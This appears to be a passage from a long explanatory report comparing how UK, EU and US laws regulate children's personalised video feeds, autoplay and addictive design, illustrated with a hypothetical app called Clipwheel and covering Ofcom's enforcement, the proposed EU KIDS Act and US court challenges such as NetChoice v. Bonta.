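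Ofcom has opened far more cases. By December 2025 it had investigated 92 services and issued three fines, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). Many of its cases concern pornography sites without adequate age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. Later that month it began investigating the company behind Pornhub.

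Feeds have proved harder to regulate. In March 2026 Ofcom asked TikTok and YouTube how they would make their recommendations safer, and both replied that their feeds were already safe, according to Our Safer Schools (2026). Ofcom promised to drive change "by all means necessary", according to *Protecting children online* by the law firm Slaughter and May. On 16 July it opened an investigation into whether TikTok was doing enough to protect children from harmful content.

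That investigation focuses on how TikTok works out users' ages. TikTok relies partly on age inference, or deducing a likely age from behaviour. *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026) reports that Kate Davies, Ofcom's director for strategy and research, said Ofcom's guidance does not list this as an effective method. TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations and that its methods were in line with those of its main competitors. If Ofcom prevails, TikTok may have to change how it identifies children before anyone settles whether its feed is safe for them.

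### What companies have changed

Around the time the ICO's code took full effect in 2021, TikTok said it would stop sending push notifications to children in the evening and at night. Ofcom's pressure has also led to changes, mainly on contact risk. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to new measures against grooming. These include tighter contact settings, controls on direct messages and AI tools to detect suspicious behaviour, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. Snapchat had begun rolling out its measures by 6 November.

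The companies promised less on content. Slaughter and May reports that Meta pledged to extend only some of its controls on sensitive content to more of its service. TikTok and YouTube committed to no significant changes.

### Are children seeing less harmful content?

Ofcom's surveys suggest that children's exposure to harmful content has not fallen under the child safety duties. In May 2026 Ofcom reported that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content online within four weeks, little changed since the duties began, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). Among children of secondary-school age, 53% had encountered it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube. Our Safer Schools adds that exposure to suicide, self-harm and bullying content had stayed level or risen. Ofcom's overall figure in 2024 was 62%, but it came from a different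 survey, of 13- to 17-year-olds, so the two numbers do not show a rise.

In the survey, 35% of children said they had come across harmful content while scrolling and only 1% while searching for it, whereas Saffari and Pierri concluded from their test accounts that search is the main route to harm. (CARE reports the 35% as a share of children who had come across harmful content, while Our Safer Schools reports it as a share of all 11- to 17-year-olds.) The children may not always remember or admit to a search, but the gap is wide enough to support Ofcom's focus on feeds.

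In October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory review, the *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). The review found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

This is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that the codes have failed. Nine months is a short time, and Britain has no comparison group of children outside the law to show whether exposure would have risen without it. The headline figure also counts every child who saw any harmful content, however little. If a new filter cut the girl's harmful clips from 40 in four weeks to 10, she would still be one of the 73%. Still, a large fall across most platforms would probably have shown up in the surveys, and there is no sign of one.

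The Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*, which uses Ofcom's tracking survey, found that platforms became more than twice as likely to tell a child they would look into a report, but less likely to remove the content. Children may have started reporting milder material, but the pattern is also consistent with platforms improving their replies to reports faster than their moderation.

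### Too vague, too weak or too strict?

Some critics think the ICO's code gives companies too much discretion. In the ICO's call for evidence, one respondent said that online services were "using and abusing" its framework for assessing children's best interests to put business first, and wanted the ICO to do the assessments itself. Another said that the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" had been hard to interpret at first, and the ICO has since clarified it. The ICO describes the code as deliberately flexible, so that each service takes steps in proportion to its own risks. This flexibility is reasonable for a code that covers both toy makers and search engines, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, as in the argument over whether profiling is "essential" to a feed.

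Respondents also complained of weak enforcement, particularly against adult sites that children were visiting in large numbers. The ICO replied that its code covers all such services but that it had prioritised social media and video platforms because so many children use them. STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'* reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, answers similar criticism by pointing to the new protections against grooming, while conceding that "more change is needed". Both regulators' priorities are defensible, but the data code has been in force since 2020 and it is still unsettled how far a company may profile a teenager to fill her feed.

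Ofcom's code also gives companies good reason to block too much, because they must filter clips that are only potentially harmful and risk a large fine if they filter too little. Eating-disorder recovery videos are again an obvious example of what they might wrongly block. Adults who decline an age check may also lose access to some videos.

Under Ofcom's safeguards, users can appeal if a company wrongly restricts their content or mistakes them for a child, and companies that depart from the recommended measures must have particular regard to free expression and privacy. The code doesn't recommend scanning private messages to improve feeds. Someone who posted a recovery video can benefit from an appeal only if she notices that its audience has shrunk. An appeal does little for a 14-year-old who never learns that the video exists. Surveys of children's exposure to harmful content cannot measure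 how much helpful content they miss.

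## What does EU law require, and what would the proposed KIDS Act add?

EU law already covers features such as autoplay in general terms, whereas Britain's main duties on harmful content do not cover them. In September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a regulation known as the KIDS Act that would name such features individually. As of 5 December 2026, only the existing law, the Digital Services Act, is in force. The KIDS Act will not become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree to it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

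### What the Digital Services Act already requires

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It does not name specific features or set default settings.

A platform counts as accessible to minors if its terms allow them, if it is aimed at or mainly used by them, or if the company otherwise knows that some of its users are minors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) interpret the last condition broadly. A company should know that minors use its app if, for example, the app is known to appeal to them or independent research has found them there. Terms that forbid minors don't exempt a company unless it also takes effective steps to keep them out. In practice, this is close to Britain's "likely to be accessed"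 test, with one large exception for small firms (those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million).

Suppose Clipwheel also has three million monthly users in the EU and employs 80 people. It admits 14-year-olds and is too big for the exception, so Article 28 applies to it.

The same article bans advertising based on profiling when the company is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Clipwheel could not use the girl's interest in dieting to pick a slimming advert for her, but it could still use that interest to pick her next clip, because the ban covers only advertising that someone pays the platform to show. It doesn't cover promotion by influencers whom brands pay directly, which helps to explain why Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues found so much promotion in minors' TikTok feeds.

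Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, have further duties. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to minors. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This version does not have to be the default, so a 14-year-old on TikTok may get the personalised feed until she turns it off. Clipwheel is far too small for Article 38 to apply, so it does not have to offer a version without profiling.

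The Commission enforces the extra duties that apply to the largest platforms, while national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators oversee the rest (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

### What the 2025 guidelines recommend

The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" gives engineers little guidance, so in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28. They advise that platforms should, by default, make minors' accounts private and turn off features that contribute to excessive use, such as autoplay, streaks and push notifications.

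According to *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, the guidelines advise that recommender systems should not capture all or most of what minors do on the platform. The systems also should not rely on implicit signals of engagement, such as watch time and click-through rates, unless the company has assessed whether this is in minors' best interests.

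Clipwheel's feed relies on those signals. To follow the guidelines, the company could rank the girl's clips by the topics she has chosen, the accounts she follows and the clips she has marked as unwanted. Such a feed would have much less data, since most users rarely give explicit feedback. Clipwheel might therefore prefer to write an assessment concluding that watch time helps it find clips children enjoy. The company carries out that assessment itself, so the exception could let it avoid much of the rule unless regulators check its reasoning.

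The guidelines are not binding, but they have some legal effect. The European Commission states that it will apply them to the cases they describe, which limits its discretion. It calls them a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether a platform complies. National regulators may "draw inspiration" from them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 28.

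A company that leaves autoplay on for minors does not automatically break EU law, because it may protect them in some other way. Following every recommendation in the guidelines does not guarantee compliance. Ofcom's code, unlike the guidelines, offers a safe harbour, so Clipwheel's lawyers could give it a firmer answer about UK law than about EU law. The largest platforms have even less certainty under EU law, because the guidelines do not interpret their systemic-risk duties, and the Commission warns them that following the guidelines may not be enough.

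The guidelines may also change. The Commission was reviewing them in August 2026, according to *Platforms set to see EU’s full child-safety rulebook take shape by year-end* (Brandstätter, 2026).

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has relied on the systemic-risk duties in its most important case about feeds. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. Galissaire lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system.

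The Commission argued that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm its users' wellbeing, and that its screen-time tools and parental controls did too little to reduce the risk. Children can easily dismiss screen-time reminders, and parents need time and skill to use the controls. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks. TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them.

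In April 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in May that the two services were failing to enforce their own minimum age of 13.

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Both findings were still preliminary when Galissaire wrote in late September. The Commission has also made preliminary findings against four pornography platforms for failing to keep minors out, and opened proceedings against Snapchat over Article 28.

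The TikTok case shows how slow a general duty is to enforce. The Commission opened the case in February 2024 and needed two years to reach a preliminary view. It had to argue about the quality of TikTok's risk assessment as well as autoplay itself. A week before the KIDS Act appeared, a senior Commission official said a list of dos and don'ts could make enforcement faster (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*).

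Some scholars doubt the theory behind such cases. Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, argues that the law treats compulsive use as a response to stimuli such as autoplay and notifications, and so plays down its personal and social causes. Mbioh would still regulate design, but alongside measures that tackle those causes earlier. Health research gives the criticism some support, since several studies found that distress came before heavier use. But the criticism damages the law less than it seems to, because a girl who scrolls out of loneliness may still scroll for longer when the clips never stop.

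### Which services the KIDS Act would cover

The Commission published its proposal for the KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", on 17 September 2026. Most of the coverage concerned the age at which teenagers could open their own social media accounts, which the proposal sets at 15. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer's analysis for the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, describes this as a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles.

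The draft would cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, app stores, online games and gaming platforms, AI companions and general chatbots, and would set a few rules for operating system makers. It would apply to any such service that people in the EU can use, wherever the company is based. Non-profit encyclopedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities' services would be exempt.

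Only part of the proposed KIDS Act would apply to chatbots. They would have design duties under Chapter III, with supervision under the EU's AI Act. The age limits for accounts in Chapter II would apply to social networks and video-sharing platforms, not chatbots.

Small services would also lose some of their current freedom. Dreyer finds no exception for smaller or newer companies in the account age limit. Article 28 of the DSA does not currently apply to a video start-up with 12 employees and a turnover of €1 million. Under the KIDS Act, that start-up could not give a 14-year-old an ordinary account if its service had any feature the Commission considers risky.

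The proposal also takes nearly the opposite approach to Britain's Online Safety Act, which concentrates on harmful content. Each EU country has long judged for itself what children may see, because this belongs to cultural policy. Dreyer explains that the Commission stays out of this area by regulating almost entirely how services are designed, which lets it rely on its power to harmonise the EU's internal market. The drawback is that a rule against endless feeds would give the girl a pause between diet clips but would not determine whether those clips were suitable for her.

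### Design duties and compulsive use

The design duties would apply to every user unless the company has established, through age assurance, that the person is over 18. An adult who never takes an age check would therefore get the same protections as a 14-year-old, much as under Ofcom's code. The duties cover recommender systems, default settings, contact with other users, purchases, age-appropriate access, compulsive-use features, and tools for minors and their guardians.

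Article 9 deals with compulsive use. Galissaire reports that it would forbid social media and video-sharing companies to build or run their services in a way that is meant to make minors use them compulsively or too much, or is "likely" to have that effect. The word "likely" matters because a regulator would not need an internal memo proving what the company meant to do. The article also identifies particular designs:

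- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- pressure to return regularly or lose a benefit

Clipwheel's streak fits the last of these almost perfectly, since the girl loses 60 days of progress if she misses one day. Its 11 p.m. notifications would also be hard to defend. The rule on feeds is more open to argument because someone has to decide what counts as a meaningful break. A lenient regulator might accept a "Still watching?" card that disappears with one swipe and changes very little.

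In the TikTok case, the Commission has to show that TikTok handled a risk badly. Article 9 would let it begin a case with the feature itself, which should be quicker and would give Clipwheel's engineers something definite to work with.

### Which children could have an account?

Article 6 would forbid social networks and video-sharing platforms from giving accounts to under-15s if the service poses a risk to younger users' privacy, safety or protection. Dreyer lists five features that create such a risk: profiling-based recommender systems, livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations or suggested contacts from beyond the accounts a user follows, and designs that encourage heavy use. The Commission could add other features without a new law.

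Every large platform has at least one of these features, so Dreyer expects the limit to apply to all of them. A company could in principle avoid it by changing its product. Clipwheel would have to show only clips from followed accounts, keep strangers away, stop open livestreams and remove its streaks. Replacing the personalised feed with the newest clips in the library would not be enough, because those clips would still come from accounts the girl does not follow.

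For services that keep the risky features, access would depend on age.

| Age | Account | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | None | From age 3, a parent's account can give limited access to video services designed for younger children, for at most an hour a day, with recommendations and search switched off |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a guardian sets up | Fewer features; the guardian approves new contacts; at most an hour a day |
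| 15 to 17 | The teenager's own | The design duties apply until 18 |

Parents could lower a mini account's one-hour daily limit but not raise it. The limit may restrict the girl less than it seems to. If she watches 200 clips a day at an average of 18 seconds each, her total is one hour, which the limit would allow. The limit would also apply to each service separately, so she could spend an hour on Clipwheel and then another on a rival.

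The age limit applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old could still watch videos on a site that does not ask users to log in, protected only by the general design rules. Galissaire writes that 15-year-olds could open accounts without parental permission, but Dreyer points out that German parents would still have to consent to the processing of their child's data. EU data protection law requires that consent for children under 16 unless a country sets a lower age, and the KIDS Act would not change that rule.

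Once the regulation applied, companies would have six months to check whether their existing account holders were under 15. They would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check where they already had "high certainty" that someone was old enough, for example because a credit card was stored or because the account was opened so long ago, say in 2010, that its holder was very unlikely to be under 15.

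The KIDS Act would rely mostly on existing laws for enforcement. The authorities that supervise platforms under the DSA would use the same powers against breaches of the Act, and the Commission would keep its role where the DSA gives it one. For video games that are not platforms, each country would choose a regulator.

### Does the proposal reverse the burden of proof?

The expert panel that advised the Commission wanted companies to demonstrate that their services are safe for minors (MLex, *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says*, 2026). When the proposal came out, the trade press reported that it included this requirement. An article for games companies, *EU Kids Act* (Steininger, 2026), ran under a headline saying that Brussels was placing the burden of proof on providers.

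Article 28 of the DSA does not require a platform to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Under the KIDS Act, Clipwheel would have to treat a user as a minor until it had established otherwise.

For the most part, Articles 6 and 9 would not reverse the burden of proof on harm. Article 9 is a prohibition, so a regulator would still have to show that Clipwheel had broken it, even if the list of suspect designs made that easier. Article 6 applies according to a service's features, so nobody has to prove harm or safety. Even if Clipwheel ran a flawless trial on 50,000 children and found no ill effects, it would still be unable to give the girl an ordinary account while it kept its personalised feed. If the burden were truly reversed, that result would allow Clipwheel to give her one.

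The exception for under-13s comes closest to what the panel wanted. A video service must publish a risk assessment before it admits young children through their parents' accounts. But the company writes the assessment itself, and publishing one is easier than proving to a sceptical regulator that the service is safe.

For most teenagers, then, the Commission has chosen fixed rules instead of requiring companies to prove that their apps are safe. This is probably more workable, because it is hard to prove that an app harms nobody. But it also gives companies less reason to run the experiments that would show which features cause harm.

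### Overlap, privacy and messaging

The DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law could soon all apply to the same feature. In May 2026 von der Leyen promised a Digital Fairness Act aimed at "addictive and harmful design practices" (Malay Mail, 2026). The Commission has since proposed the Act, which would expand consumer law. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

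The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* addresses the overlap by reusing existing regulators instead of creating a new one, and it acknowledges the need for coordination in Article 34(7). It also argues that one age limit for the whole EU would remove differences between national laws. Both answers are reasonable, but Clipwheel still would not know from them which regulator to ask first if it added a chatbot to its video app.

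The privacy objection is harder to address, because a company cannot tell who is under 15 without learning something about everyone else. Mini accounts would also raise the question of how adults prove that they have custody of a child. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that several governments have asked for age checks that collect as little data as possible, and that some have "considerable concerns" about the custody checks. The Commission's main technical answer is an EU app that would let people prove their age to a platform.

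The proposal could also burden small and non-commercial networks. Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, wrote the day before publication that it would have "devastating effects" on the Fediverse, a network of independently run servers that includes Mastodon. He added that the Commission had conveniently exempted its own Mastodon server, which the exemption for public authorities would explain. A volunteer who runs a server for 300 people would not be exempt. If the server lets strangers contact each other, the volunteer could face the same age limit as TikTok without TikTok's staff to implement it.

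The draft does not cover messaging services. It takes most of its definitions from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, which does not count messaging apps as social networks. Dreyer finds the omission remarkable because a considerable share of the contact risks to minors arises on these services. The DSA has a similar gap, since its definition of an online platform requires a service to disseminate information to the public. A stranger who found the girl on Clipwheel could get around the app's contact safeguards by persuading her to continue the conversation on a messaging app, which is a strong argument for closing the gap during the negotiations.

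### Where the negotiations stand

Ministers from the member states discussed the proposal in Brussels on 20 November 2026. Ströbele Romero reports that nearly all welcomed its aims and that the design duties had broad support. A majority also wanted a minimum age. Estonia opposed one, arguing that children would get around it, that bans create a false sense of security, and that some children find support only online. Several other governments, including Finland, Portugal and Hungary, did not say whether they supported a minimum age.

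The mini accounts face more opposition. Austria fears that they would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands fears that children with less parental support would lose out. Slovenia objects that parents might have to join a platform just to supervise a child. Poland and Denmark want a clear age limit of 15 with no exceptions. Germany likes the stepped approach, and Italy wants a larger role for families.

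The European Parliament may push for stricter rules. In November 2025 it adopted a non-binding resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions, according to its *Protection of minors online* (2025). Members called for a minimum age of 16 to access social media and a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors, as Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports. Such a ban would go well beyond the 2025 guidelines, which let a company use engagement signals once it has assessed children's best interests.

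The governments also disagree about what they may do in the meantime. In July von der Leyen did not rule out higher national age limits, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, but the Commission now favours a single age. Spain and Sweden want the right to set a higher one. The Commission has decided to postpone national laws by 12 months to avoid overlap with the KIDS Act. That delayed Austria's law until July 2027, a delay the Austrian government says it very much regrets. Germany is still drafting its law, and Greece's is due to take effect in January 2027. The Commission must rule on France's for a second time in mid-December.

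## Which American laws govern children's feeds, and do they survive in court?

COPPA, the main federal law on children's data, does not protect 14-year-olds, and no other federal law limits what their feeds may recommend. Several states have passed their own laws, and technology companies have challenged many of them in court. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, filed most of the lawsuits and argues that the laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

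Some of these laws are design codes, which set broad duties for a whole service. Others restrict particular features, especially the personalised feed. So far, the feed restrictions have done better in court than the design codes.

### Design codes in California, Vermont and elsewhere

California adapted its 2022 code from the British one. It covers services that under-18s are likely to use and sets duties on default privacy, location, data use and age estimation. Before offering a new service or feature, a company must also assess its risks, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce any it finds (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children’s Online Data and Privacy*, 2022). Before switching on autoplay, Clipwheel would have to decide which clips count as harmful and estimate how often autoplay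 would lead a child to them.

Vermont's code, passed in 2025, is due to take effect at the start of 2027. Its main duties, as listed in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026), would require companies to assess whether minors are likely to use their services, sort users with "proportionate" age assurance, and meet a duty of care covering how design and data use affect minors. Legislators tried to keep content out of the duty of care. It covers compulsive use and emotional distress, but the content a minor viewed cannot establish either. The state could therefore base a case against Clipwheel on autoplay but not on the diet clips.

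NetChoice sued Vermont in November 2026. It objects that the law does not clearly define "proportionate" and offers no safe harbour to a company that picks one method over another. The objection is reasonable, since Clipwheel could not know in advance whether asking for a date of birth was enough.

Nebraska's code took effect in January 2026 and relies more on tools, such as a setting that lets a minor choose a chronological feed. New Jersey and Illinois have since enacted laws containing parts of a model bill by EPIC, a privacy group that also helped write Vermont's code.

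### Feed limits that parents can lift

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, protects everyone under 18. A platform needs a parent's verifiable consent before it personalises a minor's feed using information about the user or device. It needs separate permission to send notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Feeds of followed accounts and search results can fall outside the restriction, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). If the girl lived in New York and her parents refused consent, she could still follow football accounts and search for goalkeeping clips, but Clipwheel could not use her viewing history to pick the next clip.

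New York's attorney general published the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that large platforms must use third-party systems to establish age, but that users don't have to show a government identity document. NetChoice sued over this law too, in late November.

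California's SB 976 (2024) requires parental consent before a minor gets a personalised feed. By default, the child sees a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they follow, according to Local News Matters' *California acts to protect children from addictive and destructive social media* (2024). The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day. Until the end of 2026, the consent rule applies only if the company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the company must reasonably determine the user's age, so a child should no longer be able to get a personalised feed just by lying about their birthday.

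### California's ban for under-16s

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709 on 10 September 2026, after both chambers passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1709* (2026). The law bars platforms from providing "addictive features" to under-16s, and parents cannot waive the ban. It takes effect in January 2027.

The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) reproduces, names two such features, autoplay and the "addictive feed". An addictive feed selects or ranks users' posts using information about the user or the device, subject to several exceptions. The attorney general can add other features by regulation. News coverage often lists endless scrolling as well, but the definition of these features does not mention it.

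Clipwheel could keep the girl's account if it removed both features. It could show her the newest clips in its whole library, because that order uses no information about her. (The EU's proposed KIDS Act would not allow this on an ordinary account for an under-15.) It could also use the fact that she is a minor to filter out adult material.

The exceptions fit explicit preferences less well. They let the girl request or block particular clips or creators, but a saved preference for football seems to fall outside them, because it stays attached to her account and is not a request for a specific clip or creator. Clipwheel could argue that the law covers only features "intended to maximize engagement", and that a feed built on her chosen topics has a different purpose. Unless the attorney general or a court accepts that argument, the law may discourage both the kind of feed that the Knight-Georgetown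 Institute recommends and the kind the institute criticises.

The maximum penalty is $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one. If Clipwheel knowingly left autoplay on for 10,000 Californian children, it could owe up to $500 million, though the court must consider the company's size and any good-faith efforts to comply.

AB 1709 began as a complete ban on social media for under-16s. EPIC (2026) worked with legislators to turn it into a design rule, which EPIC considers more likely to work and to survive in court. *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the amended bill "still a ban on social media access". That is an overstatement, because the law expressly permits accounts without the banned features. But an app like TikTok consists mostly of a personalised video feed, and TikTok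 argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users.

| Law | Protects | Main rule | Start | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2022 code | Under-18s | Protective defaults; assess risks before launch | Planned for July 2024 | Courts have blocked parts; amended in September 2026 |
| Vermont's code | Under-18s | Duty of care over design and data | January 2027 | NetChoice has sued |
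| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No personalised feed without parental consent | 25 January 2027 | NetChoice has sued |
| California's SB 976 | Under-18s | No personalised feed without parental consent | Age checks from January 2027 | Trial judge refused to block it; on appeal |
| California's AB 1709 | Under-16s | No personalised feed or autoplay | January 2027 | Google, Meta and TikTok have sued |

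### How a court tests these laws

A judge first asks whether the law restricts speech. If Clipwheel's ranking is merely part of how a product works, the state needs little more than a sensible reason to regulate it, as it would to regulate car brakes.

If the law does restrict speech, the judge asks whether the restriction depends on what the speech is about. A ban on recommending diet clips is content-based, because someone has to look at a clip to know whether the ban applies, while a ban on autoplay is content-neutral, because it applies to every clip whatever its subject.

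A content-based law usually faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it, and few laws survive this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

The level of scrutiny matters a lot because the health evidence is weak. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies mostly showed correlation, and the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm. Most research on social media and children's health is correlational too, so a feed law would probably fail strict scrutiny but have a much better chance under intermediate scrutiny.

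The Court was more lenient in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it applied intermediate scrutiny to Texas's age checks for pornography sites and upheld them. Minors have no constitutional right to see pornography, but the decision does not obviously extend to social media, which carries speech they do have a right to see, such as football clips. Masnick (2026), in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, complains that some courts are extending it anyway.

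### Why the duty to assess harmful content failed

NetChoice challenged California's 2022 code in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, and in September 2023 a federal judge blocked the whole law before it could take effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the block on the law's risk assessments. The assessments required companies to give their opinion on which lawful content might harm children and then keep children away from it. The court treated this as compelled speech and censorship by proxy, so it applied strict scrutiny. It found that California had less restrictive options, such as educating parents and children or offering companies incentives to provide filters.

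The same ruling lifted the block on rules that limit how companies collect, use and sell children's data, and that bar them from tracking a child's location without an obvious sign that they are doing so, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom and Attorney General Bonta on appellate court decision* (2024). Companies can follow these rules without judging the content of any clip.

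The trial judge blocked the entire code again in March 2025, reasoning that whether children are likely to use a service depends partly on its content. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed that order as well, but kept the block on rules against harmful uses of data and manipulative design because it found those rules too vague. Newsom signed changes to the code in September 2026, alongside AB 1709.

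This makes the British approach hard to copy in the United States. Courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to a state law that, like Ofcom's rules, made companies assess lawful content and keep some of it out of children's feeds.

### Is a personalised feed speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to remove or demote. But it left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior and don't apply any of the platform's own standards. The Court also made it harder to win a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An as-applied challenge concerns only the law's effect on a particular company.

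That distinction helped SB 976 in September 2025, when the Ninth Circuit ruled on the law in a second case also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The judges refused to block the feed limits because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform builds it, and a trade association could not show this for all its members at once. They did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because it singled out one kind of information by its content and failed the strict scrutiny that such rules must pass.

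Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested parts of SB 976. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he reasoned that barring self-harm videos is a value judgement, which can be expressive. But when a company shows someone cat videos only because its software predicts that the person will watch, he didn't think the company was saying that cats are good. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in.

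This describes Clipwheel's simple formula well, but real feeds also include adjustments, such as discounts for repeated authors and penalties for harmful clips, that reflect a view about what a good feed contains. On Davila's reasoning, a company that ranks purely for engagement has the weakest claim to free speech protection, and each safeguard it adds to the ranking could strengthen that claim. A court could avoid this odd result by treating personalisation and safeguards separately, but a real ranking system combines both in the same score.

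Davila ruled only that the companies were unlikely to win, and the case is now before the Ninth Circuit. In December 2024, he had blocked another part of SB 976, which limited notifications at night and during school hours. That part was content-neutral, but it left out too much of the problem because it restricted social media companies while letting other apps send children notifications during the same hours.

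### The mixed record of broader limits

Several states restrict access to social media itself, which burdens more speech than a feed limit does. On 27 February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, less than two months after it took effect. This order is also preliminary (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California's one-hour default is narrower because it applies to the feed.

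Other states have won on appeal. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio's parental-consent law in June 2026, and in October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's restrictions on under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Masnick says the Ohio ruling opens with selected horror stories and ignores evidence that complicates the picture. But in August an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a similar law in Tennessee, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

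NetChoice is preparing to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court, according to a filing quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). A ruling would guide lower courts on parental consent but might not settle whether ranking is speech. In July the Court issued an unsigned order that let Texas enforce its app-store law while lawsuits continue, without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

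### Regulating a product or restricting what people read?

Supporters of feed limits argue that the limits regulate how a product operates and leave every post available. Under AB 1709, the girl could still search for a diet clip or follow the person who made it, but Clipwheel could not use her past viewing to keep choosing similar clips for her. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, describes the bill as targeting "the design, not the speech" in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026). In *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*, EPIC accuses the industry of treating content-neutral rules as limits on content despite their plain wording.

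Opponents reply that a right to read is worth less if the state removes the tools people use to find things. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in the SB 976 appeal in which EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation argue that the law violates the rights of teenagers as well as companies. Teenagers can search only for things they already know about, whereas a recommender system can show them things they would never have thought to look for.

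This is a real drawback, but a state could reduce it by allowing recommendations based on topics that a child has chosen. The objection about adults is harder to answer. A 40-year-old New Yorker who wants to keep her personalised feed must prove that she is an adult, even if she has always used the app under a false name. If she refuses, she can still read every post, but she loses the personalised feed. Safeguards such as New York's ban on requiring government identity documents reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it.

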